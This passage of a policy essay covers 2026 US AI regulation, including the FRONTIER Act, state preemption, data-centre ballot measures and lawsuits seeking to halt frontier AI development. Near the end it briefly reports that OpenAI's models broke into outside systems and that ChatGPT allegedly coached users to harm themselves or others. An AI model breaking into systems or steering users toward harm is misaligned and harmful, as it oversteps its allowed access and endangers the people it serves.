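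The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Trump could veto a new version, and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees a chance of a federal standard. That standard would do little directly for people treated unfairly by an algorithm, because the bill addresses catastrophic risks. AI ethics researchers' gains from the preemption fight are mostly defensive. States can still pass discrimination laws, but they can also weaken them, as Colorado did.

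### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption say that differing state laws make AI more expensive to build and slower to spread. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The count of 1,134 state bills also makes the burden look larger than it is, because most never became law and many of the enacted ones cover separate subjects, such as deepfakes or government purchasing.

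The argument for federal preemption is much stronger for frontier models. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily make it safe in different ways for California and New York. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that no state legislature can match. Obernolte said his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The argument is weaker for hiring software, because employers already deal with different state laws on wages, leave and discrimination.

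### AI Now and the data centre campaigns

States and towns also control much of what companies need to build data centres, including land, water and tax breaks. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned about the energy that large models use, and AI Now regards control of computing as a source of the industry's political power. On 3 December 2025 AI Now published the *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (Brennan and Finn, 2025), a guide for people who want to stop or restrict new data centres. It recommends local and state policies, with weaker alternatives for places where the strongest ones are not feasible. A fuller version followed in 2026 with federal proposals and sample wording for laws.

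Local Progress (2026), a network of local elected officials, adapted the toolkit into a policy memo for its members. AI Now's Alli Finn taught a webinar for organisers in April 2026, and speakers at the toolkit's launch included people who had campaigned in Tucson, Georgia and Raleigh. This help is more practical than another report on the industry's power, because a town councillor who has never dealt with a data centre can start from a draft.

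On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the number of states at 13. The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Urbana, Piqua and other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while Sunbury, Defiance and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Some votes elsewhere were advisory, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

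*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures opposed data centre development. That figure doesn't represent the whole country, because residents initiated more than half of the measures, usually in places where people were already angry. But opposition extended beyond those places. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

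### Residents and researchers

Most of the credit for these results belongs to residents, who knew without a research institute's help that their bills had gone up. Voters told reporters they worried about electricity and water supplies, noise from cooling systems and generators, and the amount of land involved. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors.

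Anger over utility bills had already helped Democrats win two seats on Georgia's public service commission in November 2025, a month before AI Now published its toolkit. In Memphis, Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution had been fighting pollution from xAI's data centre. AI Now learned from them, and its *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* thanks participants in a training session for organisers in Memphis for their tactics and experience.

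The clearest link between a campaign and the text of a law is in Ohio. In March 2026 the grassroots group Conserve Ohio proposed a statewide ban on data centres using more than 25 megawatts, the same limit that Sunbury and Defiance later adopted. Ballotpedia reported that the group postponed the statewide vote until 2027 and instead supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. No similar link is known between AI Now's toolkit and an Ohio ballot measure.

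Researchers probably had more effect on the wider argument. Good Jobs First, which studies public subsidies and contributed to AI Now's toolkit, calculated that Texas's tax exemption for data centres was approaching a projected cost of $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who won a Texas Senate seat that night, had called for ending the exemption. Unlike a substation, the cost of a tax break isn't visible to residents, so someone has to calculate it. However, Good Jobs First is a long-standing critic of corporate subsidies, not an AI ethics institute, and candidates could have used its figures without AI Now's help.

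It is also unclear how far these votes advance the rest of the AI ethics agenda. Data centres can bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue, and a company that loses in one town can look for another that wants them. A ban in Granville does not help a job applicant there whom software has rejected. But campaigns about electricity have brought AI policy to people who would not read an impact assessment, and several politicians they helped elect will now have to decide what to do about the companies behind the data centres. Maine's outgoing governor, for example, vetoed a statewide pause on data centres, and her successor has called for one.

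### The November 2026 lawsuit

Nine days after the elections, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

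The complaint relies partly on the companies' own warnings. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), it cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and Elon Musk, who said in 2023 that AI could cause "civilization destruction". The plaintiffs treat such statements as evidence that the companies know their products are dangerous, whereas many critics in 2023 treated them as marketing or a distraction from present harms. The plaintiffs also argue that no other industry may treat developing unsafe products "as inevitable", an objection AI ethics researchers have raised for years.

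Public Citizen had worked with both sides before the suit. It contributed to AI Now's data centre toolkit and accused AI companies of hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks while, in its view, opposing safeguards. AI Now and DAIR are not plaintiffs, so the suit is better evidence that campaigners are combining the two sets of arguments than that AI ethics researchers have accepted warnings of extinction. The suit may well fail, because a judge would have to decide that a general law on business practices can stop an entire industry's research. The companies can also reply that a chief executive's guess about the future does not prove a present public nuisance.

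State officials have also combined complaints about present harms with concerns about future AI. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They asked for financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that it is aligned with human values. In June, Florida had sued OpenAI over harm to children, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that, after Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. OpenAI's models had also broken into outside systems that summer, so the pause can't be credited to Florida's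 request alone.
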